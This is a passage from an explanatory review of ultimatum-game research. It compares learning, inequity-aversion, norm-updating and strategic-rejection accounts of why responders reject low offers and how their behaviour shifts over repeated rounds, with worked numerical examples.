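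The starting values also rest on very few decisions. The American responders had received only six offers of about 1, 2 or 3 out of 10 in those two rounds, and had rejected three of them. The simulated Americans therefore began by accepting offers of each size half the time. With these starting values, an offer of 1 would have earned a proposer 4.5 on average, and a roughly equal split about 4. In Ljubljana only one offer was as low as 2, and the responder rejected it, so the simulated Slovenians started with no propensity to accept an offer of 2 or less. Under the basic rule, responders never play a strategy with a propensity of zero, so that propensity can never grow. These responders could learn to accept such offers only in the versions with experimentation, where part of each payoff is added to the propensities of neighbouring thresholds.

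Gale and colleagues suggest that the first rejections come from a habit of refusing bad deals that people bring into the laboratory. Outside it, people rarely bargain anonymously over a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Refusing a bad deal can earn them a reputation for toughness, or they can look for a better one elsewhere. In the laboratory, refusing only loses them money. This is plausible, but the learning account then explains only how slowly the habit wears off and gives no reason for it to get stronger.

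### The thresholds that people report

If people are selfish and reject only by mistake, the most common threshold should be zero, and each higher threshold should be rarer than the one below it. A responder with a threshold of 10% never earns less than one with a threshold of 30%, whatever proposers offer, and sometimes earns more. Mistakes can keep high thresholds in the population, but selection always favors lower ones.

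Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, tested this view against eight studies that used the strategy method. They found that fewer responders set their minimum acceptable offer below 25% of the pie than between 25% and 50%. They also pooled decisions from eleven direct-response studies. A selfish person who sometimes errs should accept any positive offer more often than not, but people rejected a range of low positive offers more often than they accepted them.

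Akdeniz and van Veelen also argue that the offers of around 22% in Gale and colleagues' model come mainly from how it models mistakes. A confused responder in that model picks any threshold from 1 to 40 with equal probability, so the average mistaken threshold is about half the pie. When Akdeniz and van Veelen replaced these mistakes with small steps up or down from a player's current strategy, they needed a much higher rate of mistakes to produce the same average offers and thresholds.

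This is a strong objection to the idea that selfishness and mistakes alone can explain why people reject. It is a weaker objection to Roth and Erev's simulations, which start from observed behavior and are meant to describe the next ten or hundred rounds. That is too short a time for selection to put the thresholds in order. Akdeniz and van Veelen conclude that a successful model has to include some benefit from rejecting. A reputation for toughness would be one such benefit, and Gale and colleagues mention it but don't include it in their equations.

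### How hard it is for proposers to learn

The account also assumes that proposers learn fairly quickly which offers pay. Brenner and Vriend (2003), in *On the Behavior of Proposers in Ultimatum Games*, tested this by replacing human responders with computer players. They had 59 people make offers from a pie of 9 for 100 rounds. This setup removed most reasons to be fair, because the proposers knew that the responders were computer players whose behavior never changed, and that each would accept any offer larger than one it had already accepted.

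The smallest possible offer, 1, always earned the most on average. The computer responders accepted it 30%, 50% or 70% of the time, depending on the group, and each larger offer earned noticeably less. Proposers in all three groups began at around 4. Their offers fell by only about 0.004 to 0.012 units per round over most of the session, and no group's average came close to 1.

Brenner and Vriend then simulated 1,000 proposers who followed the Roth–Erev rule. Their offers drifted down slowly from about 5, and they didn't find the best offer either. Even simulated players who used a nearly optimal learning method settled on offers well above 1, because they stopped experimenting too early. High offers can therefore persist even when responders don't change and low offers would pay better.

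This weakens one argument for the learning account but doesn't refute the account. If proposers keep making generous offers when stingy ones would earn more, their generosity in ordinary experiments doesn't show that they have learned to avoid rejection. However, proposers did react to rejections as expected. They made lower offers in groups whose responders accepted more often, and most of the difference appeared within the first ten rounds. Proposers in an ordinary ultimatum game also have an easier task, because the offers that pay best are close to the ones they start with.

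*On the Stochasticity of Ultimatum Games* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports a later experiment in which 634 students each made 200 offers to computer responders. The pie was 200 points, and the possible offers were 50, 100, 150 and 200. An offer of 50 had a 44% chance of acceptance and earned 66 points on average, compared with 55 points for an offer of 100. Some proposers saw the exact chances of acceptance on the screen every time they chose, and the others had to discover them.

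Proposers who had to discover the odds offered 91 points on average, and those who saw them offered 74. Learning was clearly part of the difficulty, but the informed proposers still offered about 72 points in the last 50 rounds. Among them, the more risk-averse students offered 79 points on average and the rest 67. Students who failed a simple test of handling probabilities offered 81, and those who passed offered 67.

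The Roth–Erev rule does not separately represent caution or odds shown on a player's screen. Real proposers may avoid low offers for such reasons from the first round, before they have any rejections to learn from. Responders would then get few low offers even if proposers learned nothing, so if responders were learning what pays, their acceptance of low offers should still rise slowly.

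## The view that tastes for fairness are fixed and mistakes become rarer

Roth and Erev simulate responders who care only about money and are slow to learn how to get it. Many economists instead assume that responders understand the game but care about something besides money. On this view, a responder who rejects 2 out of 10 isn't making a mistake. She dislikes earning 2 while the proposer earns 8, and she is willing to give up the 2 to prevent it.

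A taste for fairness has no obvious reason to change over ten rounds, but this view can still account for Cooper and Dutcher's result if people make fewer mistakes with practice. Responders who prefer to reject low offers will then do so more consistently, and the acceptance rate for those offers will fall without any change in taste.

### A responder who dislikes earning less

The best-known model of such tastes dates from 1999, when Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed that some people dislike unequal outcomes, especially when they are the ones who get less. For two players,

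utility = own money − *a* × (how much more the other earns) − *b* × (how much less the other earns)

Here *a* measures how much a player minds being behind, and *b* measures how much she minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that *b* is no larger than *a* and below 1, because a person with a *b* of 1 would throw away a dollar to shrink her lead.

Call the pie 1, and suppose the proposer offers a share *s* below one half. If the responder accepts, she gets *s* and he gets 1 − *s*, so she is behind by 1 − 2*s*. Accepting is therefore worth *s* − *a*(1 − 2*s*) to her. Rejecting leaves both with nothing, which is worth 0. She accepts when the first number is larger, and that happens when *s* is above

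*a* / (1 + 2*a*)

With *a* = 0.5, this threshold is 25% of the pie. If she rejects an offer of exactly 25%, she loses a quarter of the pie and the proposer loses three quarters, so she will pay a dollar to take three from him. A responder with *a* = 4 will pay a dollar to take away only $1.25, and her threshold is 44%. No value of *a* raises the threshold to 50%, because an equal split doesn't put the responder behind. A responder also accepts any offer above half, because her dislike of being ahead is too weak to make her give up all her money.

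Fehr and Schmidt assume that people differ in how much they mind getting less than the other player: 30% have an *a* of 0 and accept any positive offer, 30% have an *a* of 0.5, 30% have an *a* of 1 (a threshold of 33%) and 10% have an *a* of 4. They chose these numbers after reviewing earlier ultimatum experiments, so the model's good fit to ordinary ultimatum games is only weak evidence for it.

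Bolton and Ockenfels published a similar model in 2000. Its players care about their own payoff and about their share of all the money paid out. For a given payoff of their own, they are happiest when it equals the average. They don't care how the rest is divided among the others.

The two models make different predictions for very large pies. Fehr and Schmidt's formula is linear, so a responder who rejects offers below 25% still does so when the pie is a thousand times larger. In Bolton and Ockenfels' model, even a small share of a huge pie is too much money to refuse. Cooper and Kagel describe an experiment by Andersen and colleagues in which the highest stakes were a thousand times the lowest. At the highest stakes, more than three quarters of proposers offered less than 20% of the pie, partly because the instructions encouraged low offers. Responders rejected one offer out of 24, whereas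 Fehr and Schmidt's mix of types would have rejected about a dozen.

Both models poorly predicted the results of an experiment by Kagel and Wolfe, who added a third player with no decision to make. If the responder rejected her share of the $15, she and the proposer got nothing, but the third player got a consolation prize. With a prize of $12, rejecting a low offer puts the responder further behind than accepting it, so someone who dislikes being behind should accept. Responders rejected about a fifth of offers whether the prize was $12 or nothing. They seem to have been reacting to the proposer rather than to the final distribution of money.

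This counts against the two formulas, but the argument about mistakes requires only that responders' thresholds stay fixed, for whatever reason.

### How fewer mistakes could lower acceptance

A responder with a fixed threshold who never errs behaves the same way in every round, so if she would reject an offer of 20% in round 1, she would also reject it in round 10. The small changes over time that Cooper and Dutcher report rule out this version of the view, unless they come from a changing mix of players.

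To add mistakes, economists often use a logit rule, under which people usually choose what they prefer and rarely make expensive mistakes. If accepting is worth *U* and rejecting is worth 0,

probability of accepting = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*λU*))

The number *λ* is the precision of the responder's choices. When *λ* is 0, she is equally likely to accept or reject any offer, and as *λ* grows, her choices approach those of a responder who makes no errors. At her threshold, *U* is 0 and she accepts half the time, however precise she is.

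For a responder with *a* = 0.5, accepting an offer of 10% is worth 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.3, and accepting 40% is worth 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. If her precision rises from 2 to 5, her acceptance of the 10% offer falls from about 35% to 18%, and her acceptance of the 40% offer rises from about 65% to 82%. Her acceptance curve becomes steeper around her threshold of 25%, as it does in the pooled data. The view also fits the absence of further change after round ten, if people quickly get used to the screen and the rules.

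A real session includes selfish responders as well as those who care about fairness. When selfish responders make fewer mistakes, they accept low offers more often, which works against the decline in acceptance. The next table gives the combined acceptance rates for Fehr and Schmidt's four types, in the proportions they assumed. The precision levels are again invented.

| Offer | Precision 2 | Precision 5 | Precision 10 | No mistakes |
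|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 25% | 23% | 30% |
| 20% | 41% | 37% | 35% | 30% |
| 30% | 50% | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| 40% | 61% | 74% | 85% | 90% |
| 50% | 73% | 92% | 99% | 100% |

As precision rises from 2 to 10, acceptance falls for offers of 10% and 20% and rises for offers of 30% or more. The direction changes at about the same point in Cooper and Dutcher's data. The falls are also fairly small, because the selfish responders partly offset them. This is impressive for a model whose types were chosen more than a decade before the pooled study.

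The last row, however, conflicts with how real responders behave. A precision of 2 implies that responders reject more than a quarter of equal splits, and a precision of 5 implies that they reject 8%. Real responders accept nearly all equal splits from the start, so their precision would have to begin near 10. From there, more practice still lowers acceptance of 20% offers from 35% to 30%, but it raises acceptance of 10% offers from 23% to 30%, because the other types already reject nearly all 10% offers and only the selfish responders have many mistakes left to correct.

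A defender of this view has two replies. There may be fewer purely selfish responders than Fehr and Schmidt assumed, in which case they would offset less of the fall in acceptance. Assuming the same precision for all offers is also probably too crude. An equal split is obviously acceptable, while an offer of 15% may take some thought, so a beginner could respond reliably to the first and erratically to the second. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the account more flexible and so harder to test.

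### Evidence that both fairness and mistakes matter

Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr (2008), in *Fairness, Errors and the Power of Competition*, give the best evidence for combining tastes for fairness with mistakes. They had 238 students in Zurich play 20 rounds of either an ordinary ultimatum game or one of several versions with competition. In two of these versions, two or five responders decided on the same offer at once, and if several accepted, the computer randomly picked one to receive it.

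Competition among responders distinguishes selfish people who make mistakes from people who care about fairness. If a selfish responder thinks somebody else will accept, she has less to lose by rejecting, because she might not have won the money anyway. She should therefore reject by mistake more often. A responder who dislikes earning less than the proposer should reject less often, because her rejection no longer stops the proposer from earning more than she does.

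Responders rejected much less often when they competed with other responders. For an average offer, the estimated chance of rejection was 27 percentage points lower with two responders than with one, and 53 points lower with five. The average accepted offer was 43% of the pie with one responder, 26% with two and 16% with five. Responders who expected all their rivals to reject were 37 percentage points more likely to reject, as the fairness model predicts.

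In the fourth version, two proposers competed for one responder, and mistakes were needed to explain the results. A model with fairness but no mistakes predicts that the proposers outbid each other until they offer at least 98% of the pie, but the average accepted offer was 70%. A proposer who expects his rival to bid too low now and then has less reason to offer nearly everything. Fischbacher and colleagues used Fehr and Schmidt's four types unchanged and estimated only the size of the mistakes. The combined model predicted the distribution of offers well in all four versions and fitted better than a model of selfish players who make mistakes.

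However, this doesn't show that mistakes become rarer. Fischbacher and colleagues estimated a single error size from only the last ten rounds, because behavior had settled by then. For the ordinary ultimatum game, it corresponds to a precision of about 10. They didn't estimate precision for the early rounds, so we can't tell whether it was lower then, and they don't argue that it was.

They did check whether rejections changed over time. For an offer of a given size, the chance of rejection in the ordinary game fell by about 0.6 percentage points per round. This trend was only weakly significant and largely disappeared when they excluded the first two rounds. But their equation assumed that rejections changed in the same direction for offers of every size. If responders were becoming stricter about low offers and more lenient about middling ones, it would have shown only the net effect.

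### Learning from payoffs that include unfairness

A related explanation combines fairness with the trial-and-error learning of Roth and Erev. Cooper and Stockman proposed it in *Fairness and learning* in 2002, after an experiment designed to distinguish between the two. According to the grant summary on Grantome, they planned from the start to compare fairness, learning and a hybrid of both.

Their game has three players, who decide in turn whether to contribute to a shared good. If at least two contribute, each player gets 18 tokens. Contributors pay their costs even if the good isn't provided, and later players pay more. With costs of 3/6/9, for example, the first player pays 3 to contribute, the second 6 and the third 9.

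If exactly one of the first two has contributed, the third player decides whether everyone gets the good. Cooper and Kagel compare her to a responder in the ultimatum game: she moves last, has nothing to guess, earns most by saying yes, and ends up with less than the others if she does. These are the payoffs when the first player has contributed and the second has not:

| Costs | If the third player contributes | If she doesn't |
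|---|---|---|
| 3/6/9 | 15, 18 and 9 | −3, 0 and 0 |
| 1/3/9 | 17, 18 and 9 | −1, 0 and 0 |
| 1/3/16 | 17, 18 and 2 | −1, 0 and 0 |

With costs of 1/3/16, she gains only 2 tokens by contributing, while the other two end up with 17 and 18. A player who learns which choice earns more should still contribute more often with experience, but slowly, because the gain is small. A player who has a fixed taste for fairness and makes no mistakes should not change her behavior.

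The contributions of these decisive third players changed significantly with experience in all three treatments, and fell sharply with costs of 1/3/16. Experience therefore moved people away from the choice that earned them more money, as it seems to do with very low ultimatum offers, but here the change was large.

In Cooper and Stockman's hybrid, players repeat choices that have turned out well, but a payoff counts for less if it is unfair. Fehr and Schmidt's formula roughly illustrates this. With several players, it averages the gaps between a player's payoff and each of the others'. For a third player with *a* = 0.5, contributing under costs of 1/3/16 is worth 2 − 0.5 × 15.5, or −5.75. Not contributing is worth about 0, so she learns to contribute less often. With costs of 1/3/9, contributing is worth 9 − 0.5 × 8.5, or 4.75, so she learns to keep doing it. Cooper and Stockman found that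 their hybrid fitted the data significantly better than fairness or learning alone.

The same idea carries over to the ultimatum game. Take a pie of 10 and a responder with *a* = 0.5 whose propensities to accept and to reject a given offer are both 5. If she accepts an offer of 1, the experience is worth 1 − 0.5 × 8 = −3. Her propensity to accept drops to 2, and her chance of accepting another 1 falls from 50% to 2/7, or 29%. If she accepts a 4, the experience is worth 3, and her chance of accepting another 4 rises to 8/13, or 62%. (A full model would have to keep propensities from going below zero.)

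Cooper and Kagel say that the hybrid is consistent with the pooled ultimatum data. The direction of the changes fits, but it is less clear that responders got enough practice. In the hybrid, a responder learns to refuse low offers by accepting one and disliking the result. Offers below 20% were so rare in the pooled experiments that at least three quarters of responders received none in the first five rounds, and many of those who did get one probably rejected it. Most people who got a low offer in the later rounds therefore had no earlier acceptance to learn from. In the public goods game, by contrast, a decisive third player facing costs of 1/3/16 had nearly the same uneven choice every time.

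The simpler account, in which tastes are fixed and mistakes become rarer, avoids this difficulty. A responder can become more careful by deciding about ordinary offers and then apply that care to her first very low offer.

### Why an offer from someone else should matter

Cooper and Dutcher's other finding, that responders accept more readily after a lower preceding offer, is harder for both accounts.

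A responder who accepts 3 out of 10 gets 3 and leaves the current proposer 7, regardless of what a different proposer offered her in the previous round. A fixed taste for fairness therefore gives her no reason to care about the earlier offer. Rarer mistakes don't explain why she would respond to it either, because practice makes her more consistent whatever she was last offered.

The hybrid could link one round to the next if what a responder learns from one offer spreads to offers of other sizes. Accepting a 5 is a good experience, so it should make her readier to accept the 3 that follows. Accepting a 2 is worth −1 to a responder with *a* = 0.5, so it should make her less ready to accept the 3. If she rejects the 2, she earns nothing and does not learn from it. The hybrid would therefore probably predict more acceptance after generous offers, whereas the pooled data show less.

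A taste for fairness could still produce the observed effect if the standard of fairness changed. Fehr and Schmidt measure unfairness from an equal split, reasoning that people enter the laboratory as equals and get their roles by chance. They add that the right standard is "ultimately an empirical question." If a responder instead judged offers against the ones she was used to, a 3 from one proposer would look better after a 2 from another.

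## The view that responders learn what offer is normal

A responder who judges each offer against the offers she is used to can change her behavior without changing her tastes. She dislikes a bad offer as much in round 10 as in round 1, but by round 10 she has seen nine other offers and knows better what people usually propose. On this view, such learning explains both halves of the pooled result, because responders who expected too little become stricter and those who expected too much become more lenient.

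### How the idea entered the literature

Cooper and Dutcher call models of distributional preferences static, models of adaptive learning explicitly dynamic, and models of reciprocity "implicitly dynamic." A reciprocity model usually has no equation for learning, but it includes the responder's beliefs about other people, which can change as she plays.

Two surveys from 2013 describe this in terms of a norm. Cooper and Kagel say that we should see the pooled pattern if responders have to learn a norm about acceptable offers and their starting beliefs are correct on average. Güth and Kocher write that behavior in repeated games with strangers "seems similar to learning a norm", in which an offer has to reach some threshold. Capraro (2018), in *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game*, repeats their description almost word for word to argue against the idea that proposers make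 high offers because they fail to reason backward.

All three descriptions rely on the same pooled study, so together they provide less support than they seem to. In his own experiment, Capraro tested whether people reject low offers because they think rejecting is morally right. He concluded that they don't, and that a dislike of unequal payoffs explains the rejections better. The experiment wasn't about how responders change with practice, so it neither supports nor undermines the view that they learn what offer is normal.

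### Kindness judged against a standard

The idea that judgments of kindness depend on beliefs is older than the pooled study. In Rabin's 1993 model, a player judges another player's kindness by comparing what she expects to get from him with an "equitable payoff." The comparison depends on what she thinks he will do and on what she thinks he expects her to do.

Cooper and Kagel illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players earns more by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Defecting is unkind if you expect the other player to cooperate, but most people would think it reasonable if you expect him to defect too.

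An ultimatum responder needs a slightly different kind of belief. She can see the proposer's offer, so she has to judge how it compares with what an ordinary person would have offered. Cooper and Kagel compare this to tipping. A waiter in the United States has reason to be angry about a 10% tip after good service, while a waiter in most European countries should probably be grateful for it.

Cooper and Dutcher build on a model that Charness and Rabin published in 2002. For two players,

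utility = (1 − *w*) × own money + *w* × the other player's money

The weight *w* can differ depending on whether the player is ahead or behind, and it drops by *θ* if the other player has "misbehaved." Suppose a responder normally doesn't care about the proposer's money, so her *w* is 0, and her *θ* is 0.5. The proposer offers her 2 out of 10. If she thinks this is a decent offer, accepting is worth 2 to her. If she thinks it is misbehavior, *w* falls to −0.5 and accepting is worth 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 8 = −1, so she rejects.

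The simple version of the model doesn't define misbehavior. In an appendix, Charness and Rabin compare what a player does with what a decent person would do, but their standard of decency comes from outside the model. Cooper and Dutcher's extension makes the standard depend on what the responder believes proposers offer. A responder will see nothing wrong with an offer of 2 if she thinks most people offer 2, but will take it as an insult if she thinks most offer 4 or 5. As she learns what proposers actually offer, her view of a 2 changes, and she may change her decision to accept or reject it.

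A 1995 experiment by Blount, which Cooper and Kagel also describe, shows that responders care about more than the final amounts. They were willing to accept significantly smaller offers when a computer generated the split than when a human proposer chose it. But when a third person with no stake in the game chose the split, their demands did not differ significantly from those in the ordinary game, even though rejecting an offer punished a proposer who hadn't chosen it. This fits poorly with the idea that responders only want to get back at an unkind proposer, and better with the idea that they refuse splits they think no person should have chosen.

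### Thresholds that draw together

Suppose three responders have acceptance thresholds of 10%, 30% and 50% of the pie. The first expected stingy proposers and the third expected generous ones. After several rounds of similar offers, their expectations become more alike, and their thresholds move to 25%, 30% and 35%.

| Offer | Accepted at first | Accepted later |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
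| 30% | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 40% | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Acceptance of the lowest offer falls, acceptance of the highest rises, and acceptance of the middle one stays the same. The average threshold stays at 30%, although two of the three responders have moved theirs by 15 percentage points. Cooper and Kagel likewise say that learning among real responders is subtle in the aggregate but strong in individuals.

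A much smaller convergence can produce changes of a realistic size. If thresholds in a large group follow a bell curve around 30% with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, responders accept a 20% offer about 20% of the time and a 40% offer about 80% of the time. If the standard deviation shrinks to 10 points, the acceptance rates become 16% and 84%.

Acceptance rates would look much the same if responders had fixed tastes and made fewer mistakes with experience, because the acceptance curve gets steeper in both cases. But learning a norm would make responders more like each other, while making fewer mistakes would only make each responder more consistent, leaving strict responders as strict as before. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by recording everyone's threshold in every round and comparing the spread between people with the variation within each person.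 Direct-response data contain too few decisions per responder to do this well.

### Expectations that move with each offer

Psychologists have a simple formal model of this kind of learning. If *f* is the offer that a responder expects, then accepting an offer of *s* is worth

*s* − *a* × max(*f* − *s*, 0)

and rejecting it is worth 0. The number *a* measures how much she minds getting less than she expected. After each offer, her expectation moves towards that offer by a fraction *e* of the gap:

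new *f* = *f* + *e* × (*s* − *f*)

The first equation closely resembles Fehr and Schmidt's, except that the expected offer replaces the equal split. The second is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists developed to describe how animals learn to associate events.

Suppose a responder with *a* = 2 and *e* = 0.3 expects an offer of 5 from a pie of 10. An offer of 3 falls short by 2, so accepting it is worth 3 − 2 × 2 = −1, and she rejects it. If another proposer first offers her 1, her expectation drops by 0.3 × 4, from 5 to 3.8. An offer of 3 then falls short by only 0.8, so accepting it is worth 3 − 2 × 0.8 = 1.4, and she accepts it.

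This is the effect of the preceding offer in Cooper and Dutcher's data, and fixed tastes cannot explain it. In the model, the responder learns from seeing the offer of 1, so it doesn't matter whether she accepted or rejected it.

*Necessary, Yet Dissociable Contributions of the Insular and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortices* (Gu and colleagues, 2015) used this updating rule to study patients with brain damage. In patients with damage to the insula, a region of the cortex, sensitivity to norm violations and speed of adaptation were affected differently, which is a reason to keep *a* and *e* as separate numbers. The model is now easy to use because the free software presented in *Revealing Neurocomputational Mechanisms of Reinforcement Learning and Decision-Making With the hBayesDM Package* (Ahn, Haines and Zhang, 2017) can fit it to data with a single line of code.

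The learning rule does not specify which proposers an expectation applies to. *Substantial Heritability Underlies Fairness Norm Adaptation Capability and its Neural Basis* considers whether people who receive offers from both humans and computers learn nothing from the computers' offers, keep a separate expectation for each kind of proposer, or form a single expectation from both.

A responder in this model doesn't insist on getting what she expects. She accepts when *s* is larger than

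*a* × *f* / (1 + *a*)

With *a* = 2, her threshold is two thirds of the expected offer, or about 28% of the pie if she expects the average offer of about 42%. In the pooled result, responders became stricter only about offers of 20% or less. If thresholds had converged on 42%, responders would also have become stricter about offers of 30%.

Estimates of *a* from another experiment give roughly the right threshold. Xiang, Lohrenz and Montague (2013), in *Computational Substrates of Norms and Their Violations during Social Exchange*, fitted a closely related model to the decisions of 123 people and found a median *a* of 1.75 and a mean of 3.38. For someone who expects 42% of the pie, these values give thresholds of about 27% and 32%. The agreement is encouraging but only a rough check, because the estimates varied a great deal between people and the offers came from a computer program that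 the experimenters had set up to shift people's expectations.

### A Bayesian version, in which learning slows

Xiang and colleagues assumed that responders estimate the average offer as a statistician would. A responder starts with a guess and gives it the same weight as a certain number of observed offers. Each new offer counts as one more observation, so later offers change her estimate less.

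In their experiment the pie was $20, and they assumed that everyone began by expecting $10 and that this expectation counted as much as four earlier offers. The first offer therefore moves the expectation one fifth of the way toward the amount offered, the second moves it one sixth of the way and the third one seventh. With a fixed *e* of 0.3, every offer moves it three tenths of the way, however many came before.

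For a pie of 10 and an initial expectation of 5, a first offer of 1 lowers the Bayesian responder's expectation to 4.2. With *a* = 2, an offer of 3 is then worth 0.6 to her, so she accepts it. If she sees nine offers of 5 before the 1, the 1 moves her expectation only one fourteenth of the way from 5 to 1, to about 4.7. An offer of 3 is then worth about −0.4, so she rejects it. With a fixed *e*, the 1 would have lowered her expectation to 3.8 in both cases.

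(These figures compare each offer with the expectation she held before seeing it. Xiang and colleagues instead used the expectation after the update, so in their version an offer slightly softens the standard by which the responder judges it. A first offer of 3 lowers her expectation from 5 to 4.6 and is worth −0.2 instead of −1.)

Both versions fit the finding that responders stopped changing after about ten rounds. The Bayesian responder's expectation changes less with each new offer because she has already seen many. The responder with a fixed *e* of 0.3 gives every new offer the same weight, but after ten rounds less than 3% of the original error in her expectation is left.

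The two versions give the preceding offer different weights. In the Bayesian version, it counts the same as any earlier offer. By round 9, the offers from rounds 8 and 2 each have a weight of one twelfth. With a fixed *e* of 0.3, the offer from round 8 has a weight of 30% and the one from round 2 has less than 4%. An analyst could test which version fits better by comparing the effects of recent and older offers, or by checking whether the effect of the preceding offer fades during a session. The strong effect of the preceding offer that Cooper and Dutcher found suggests that recent offers matter more, but it isn't conclusive.

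Morasse, Beauchamp and colleagues (2022), in *How do children adapt their fairness norm?*, compared the two versions with each other and with a model in which the norm never changes. They used data from 30 children aged 7 to 11, who each responded to 60 offers from a pie of 20 tokens. The fixed-fraction version fitted best. Morasse and colleagues suggest this may be because it lets each child learn at a different speed, while their Bayesian version assumes that all children learn at the same speed. The average *e* was 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.28, so the children seem to have differed a lot. A Bayesian model that let the weight of the starting guess vary between children might have done better.

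The Bayesian responder also learns how much offers vary. An offer of 3 should surprise her more if every earlier offer was 5 than if earlier offers ranged from 2 to 8. But Xiang and colleagues' equation for accepting an offer uses only the average. This is probably too simple, since Vavra and colleagues (2018), in *Expectations in the Ultimatum Game*, report that the average and the variance of expected offers have distinct effects.

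### If starting beliefs are wrong

Cooper and Kagel's condition that starting beliefs are correct on average is essential. Suppose the three responders still end up with thresholds of 25%, 30% and 35%, but start at 30%, 40% and 50% because they all expected too much. Then acceptance doesn't fall for any offer. It rises from one in three to two in three for a 30% offer and from two in three to all three for a 40% offer, while nobody accepts 20% at either time.

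If they instead start at 10%, 20% and 30%, acceptance of a 20% offer falls from two of the three to none, and acceptance of a 30% offer falls from all three to two. Acceptance doesn't rise for any offer. For acceptance to rise for some offers and fall for others, some people have to start out too pessimistic and others too optimistic.

There is some reason to think responders start this way. The pooled experiments assigned roles at random, so responders came from the same population as proposers. If each responder expected roughly what she would have offered herself, the average expectation would have matched the average early offer, which was about 42% of the pie and hardly changed later.

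But psychologists often assume that everyone starts by expecting an equal split. Xiang and colleagues assumed this, and it was also part of the model that best fitted the children's decisions. In an ordinary session, where few proposers offer more than half, a responder who starts by expecting half will almost never see an offer above her expectation, so her expectation can only fall or stay the same. With *a* = 2, her threshold drops from 33% of the pie towards 28% as she gets used to offers of 42%. If every responder started this way, acceptance could rise but not fall, which would leave the surprising half of the pooled result unexplained.

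The norm interpretation works only if people start with different expectations, but the model that best fits the children's data includes no such differences. I don't think this rules the interpretation out.

The children saw 20 medium offers, then 20 low ones, then 20 medium ones, and only their first few decisions could show much about what they had expected at the start. The criteria that Morasse and colleagues used also penalize a model for each extra parameter. Other researchers let starting points differ. For example, *Highly logical and non-emotional decisions in both risky and social contexts*, a study of autism, follows Gu and colleagues in estimating each participant's initial norm, which can be anywhere from nothing to the full amount being split.

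The pooled ultimatum data show expectations only indirectly, through how responders reacted to earlier offers. It would be better to ask responders before the first round what offers they expect. Cooper and Kagel recommend measuring beliefs directly and give an example from a different game, in which Charness and Dufwenberg paid players to report their beliefs accurately. Players who had made or received promises changed their beliefs in the direction the theory predicted.

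### If a responder rarely sees a low offer

Low offers were probably too rare for responders to learn in the way Cooper and Stockman's hybrid model requires, but responders can learn a norm from ordinary offers.

Take a responder with *a* = 2 and *e* = 0.3 who starts by expecting 2 out of 10. At first she would accept a 2, since it is no worse than she expected. She then receives offers of 5, 4 and 5, accepts them all, and comes to expect about 3.8. If the next proposer offers 2, the first low offer she has received, accepting is worth about −1.5 to her, so she rejects it.

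The rarity of low offers therefore helps to explain why acceptance of them falls. This explanation also predicts that pessimistic responders will become stricter in sessions where most proposers are generous, and stay lenient in sessions where low offers are common. Pooling the sessions could hide this difference.

The model also suggests that the fall should be small. With *a* = 2, a responder accepts an offer of 2 only if she expects less than 3. About 12% of offers in rounds 1–5 were below 30%, so if expectations resemble early offers, about 12% of responders start out expecting less than 3. Even if all of them had *a* = 2 and later began rejecting offers of 2, acceptance of those offers would fall by only about 12 percentage points. Any responders who care only about money would make the fall even smaller, because their expectations don't affect what they accept.

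### What keeps the norm from sliding

The model has a less obvious problem once proposers learn too. A responder's threshold is always lower than the offer she expects, so proposers can offer a little less than usual and still have their offers accepted. With *a* = 2 and an expected offer of 5, the threshold is 3.3. If proposers start to offer 3.5, responders gradually come to expect 3.5, and their threshold falls to 2.3. Proposers can then offer 2.5, and so on, until responders accept offers close to zero.

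Real offers don't fall in this way. The average stayed at about 42% in the pooled data, and in the 100-round experiment by Avrahami and colleagues, proposers moved quickly to an equal split. Proposers may be cautious or want to be fair, which could explain part of this. Or perhaps responders never entirely give up the equal split as a standard, and their expectations move them only partway from it.

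The responders in Avrahami and colleagues' experiment are harder to explain, because they came to demand an equal share themselves. In the model, a responder who expects 5 and has an *a* of 2 still accepts a 4. To refuse every offer below 4.9, she would need an *a* of 49. She would have to be extraordinarily sensitive to small disappointments, or have some other reason to hold out for half.

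## The view that responders reject now to get better offers later

A responder might also hold out for half because rejecting low offers leads proposers to offer more later. On this view, she gives up money now to get more in later rounds, so even a responder who cares only about money could reject a low offer.

### Who gets the better offers

In the earlier example, a responder rejects an offer of 2 in the first of ten rounds, and that proposer then offers 4 in every later round. The proposer's nine later offers total 18 units more than if he had kept offering 2, and how players are matched determines which responders receive them.

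| Matching | Her expected gain | Gain to other responders |
|---|---|---|
| Same partner throughout | 18 | 0 |
| Random re-pairing, 4 proposers | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Random re-pairing, 10 proposers | 1.8 | 16.2 |
| No pair meets twice | 0 | 18 |

(These figures assume that everyone would have accepted the lower offers.)

With ten proposers, her rejection earns the responders as a group a net 16 units, but she herself loses 0.2. A selfish responder would therefore accept the 2 and hope that others reject. If all responders reason this way, nobody rejects low offers and the proposers don't learn to offer more.

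More generally, suppose a responder rejects an offer of *x*, the rejection raises that proposer's later offers by *g*, and *T* rounds remain with *n* proposers. She gains if *gT*/*n* exceeds *x*. The responders as a group gain if *gT* exceeds *x*, which is much easier to satisfy. A responder who feels some loyalty to other responders might reject even when she expects to lose by it.

### Rejecting when no pair meets twice

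Abbink, Sadrieh and Zamir (2002), in *Fairness, Public Good, and Emotional Aspects of Punishment Behavior*, tested whether responders reject low offers to get better ones later. They had 192 people in Bonn and Jerusalem play eight rounds of a simplified game in which no pair met twice. The proposer chose between a 5–5 split, which the responder had to accept, and an 8–2 split in his favour, which she could reject. In half the sessions, he saw her decision immediately. In the others, he saw only a question mark and learned his total earnings at the end, so her rejection could not influence his later offers.

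Responders rejected 8–2 offers at an average rate of 40.6% across the sessions with visible decisions and 22.5% across those with hidden ones, so they often rejected even when nobody could learn from it. The higher rate with visible decisions is some evidence that they also reject to influence proposers, but the difference is only weakly significant (p = 0.09, one-tailed), because each treatment had just six sessions and the rates with visible decisions ranged from 10% to 80%.

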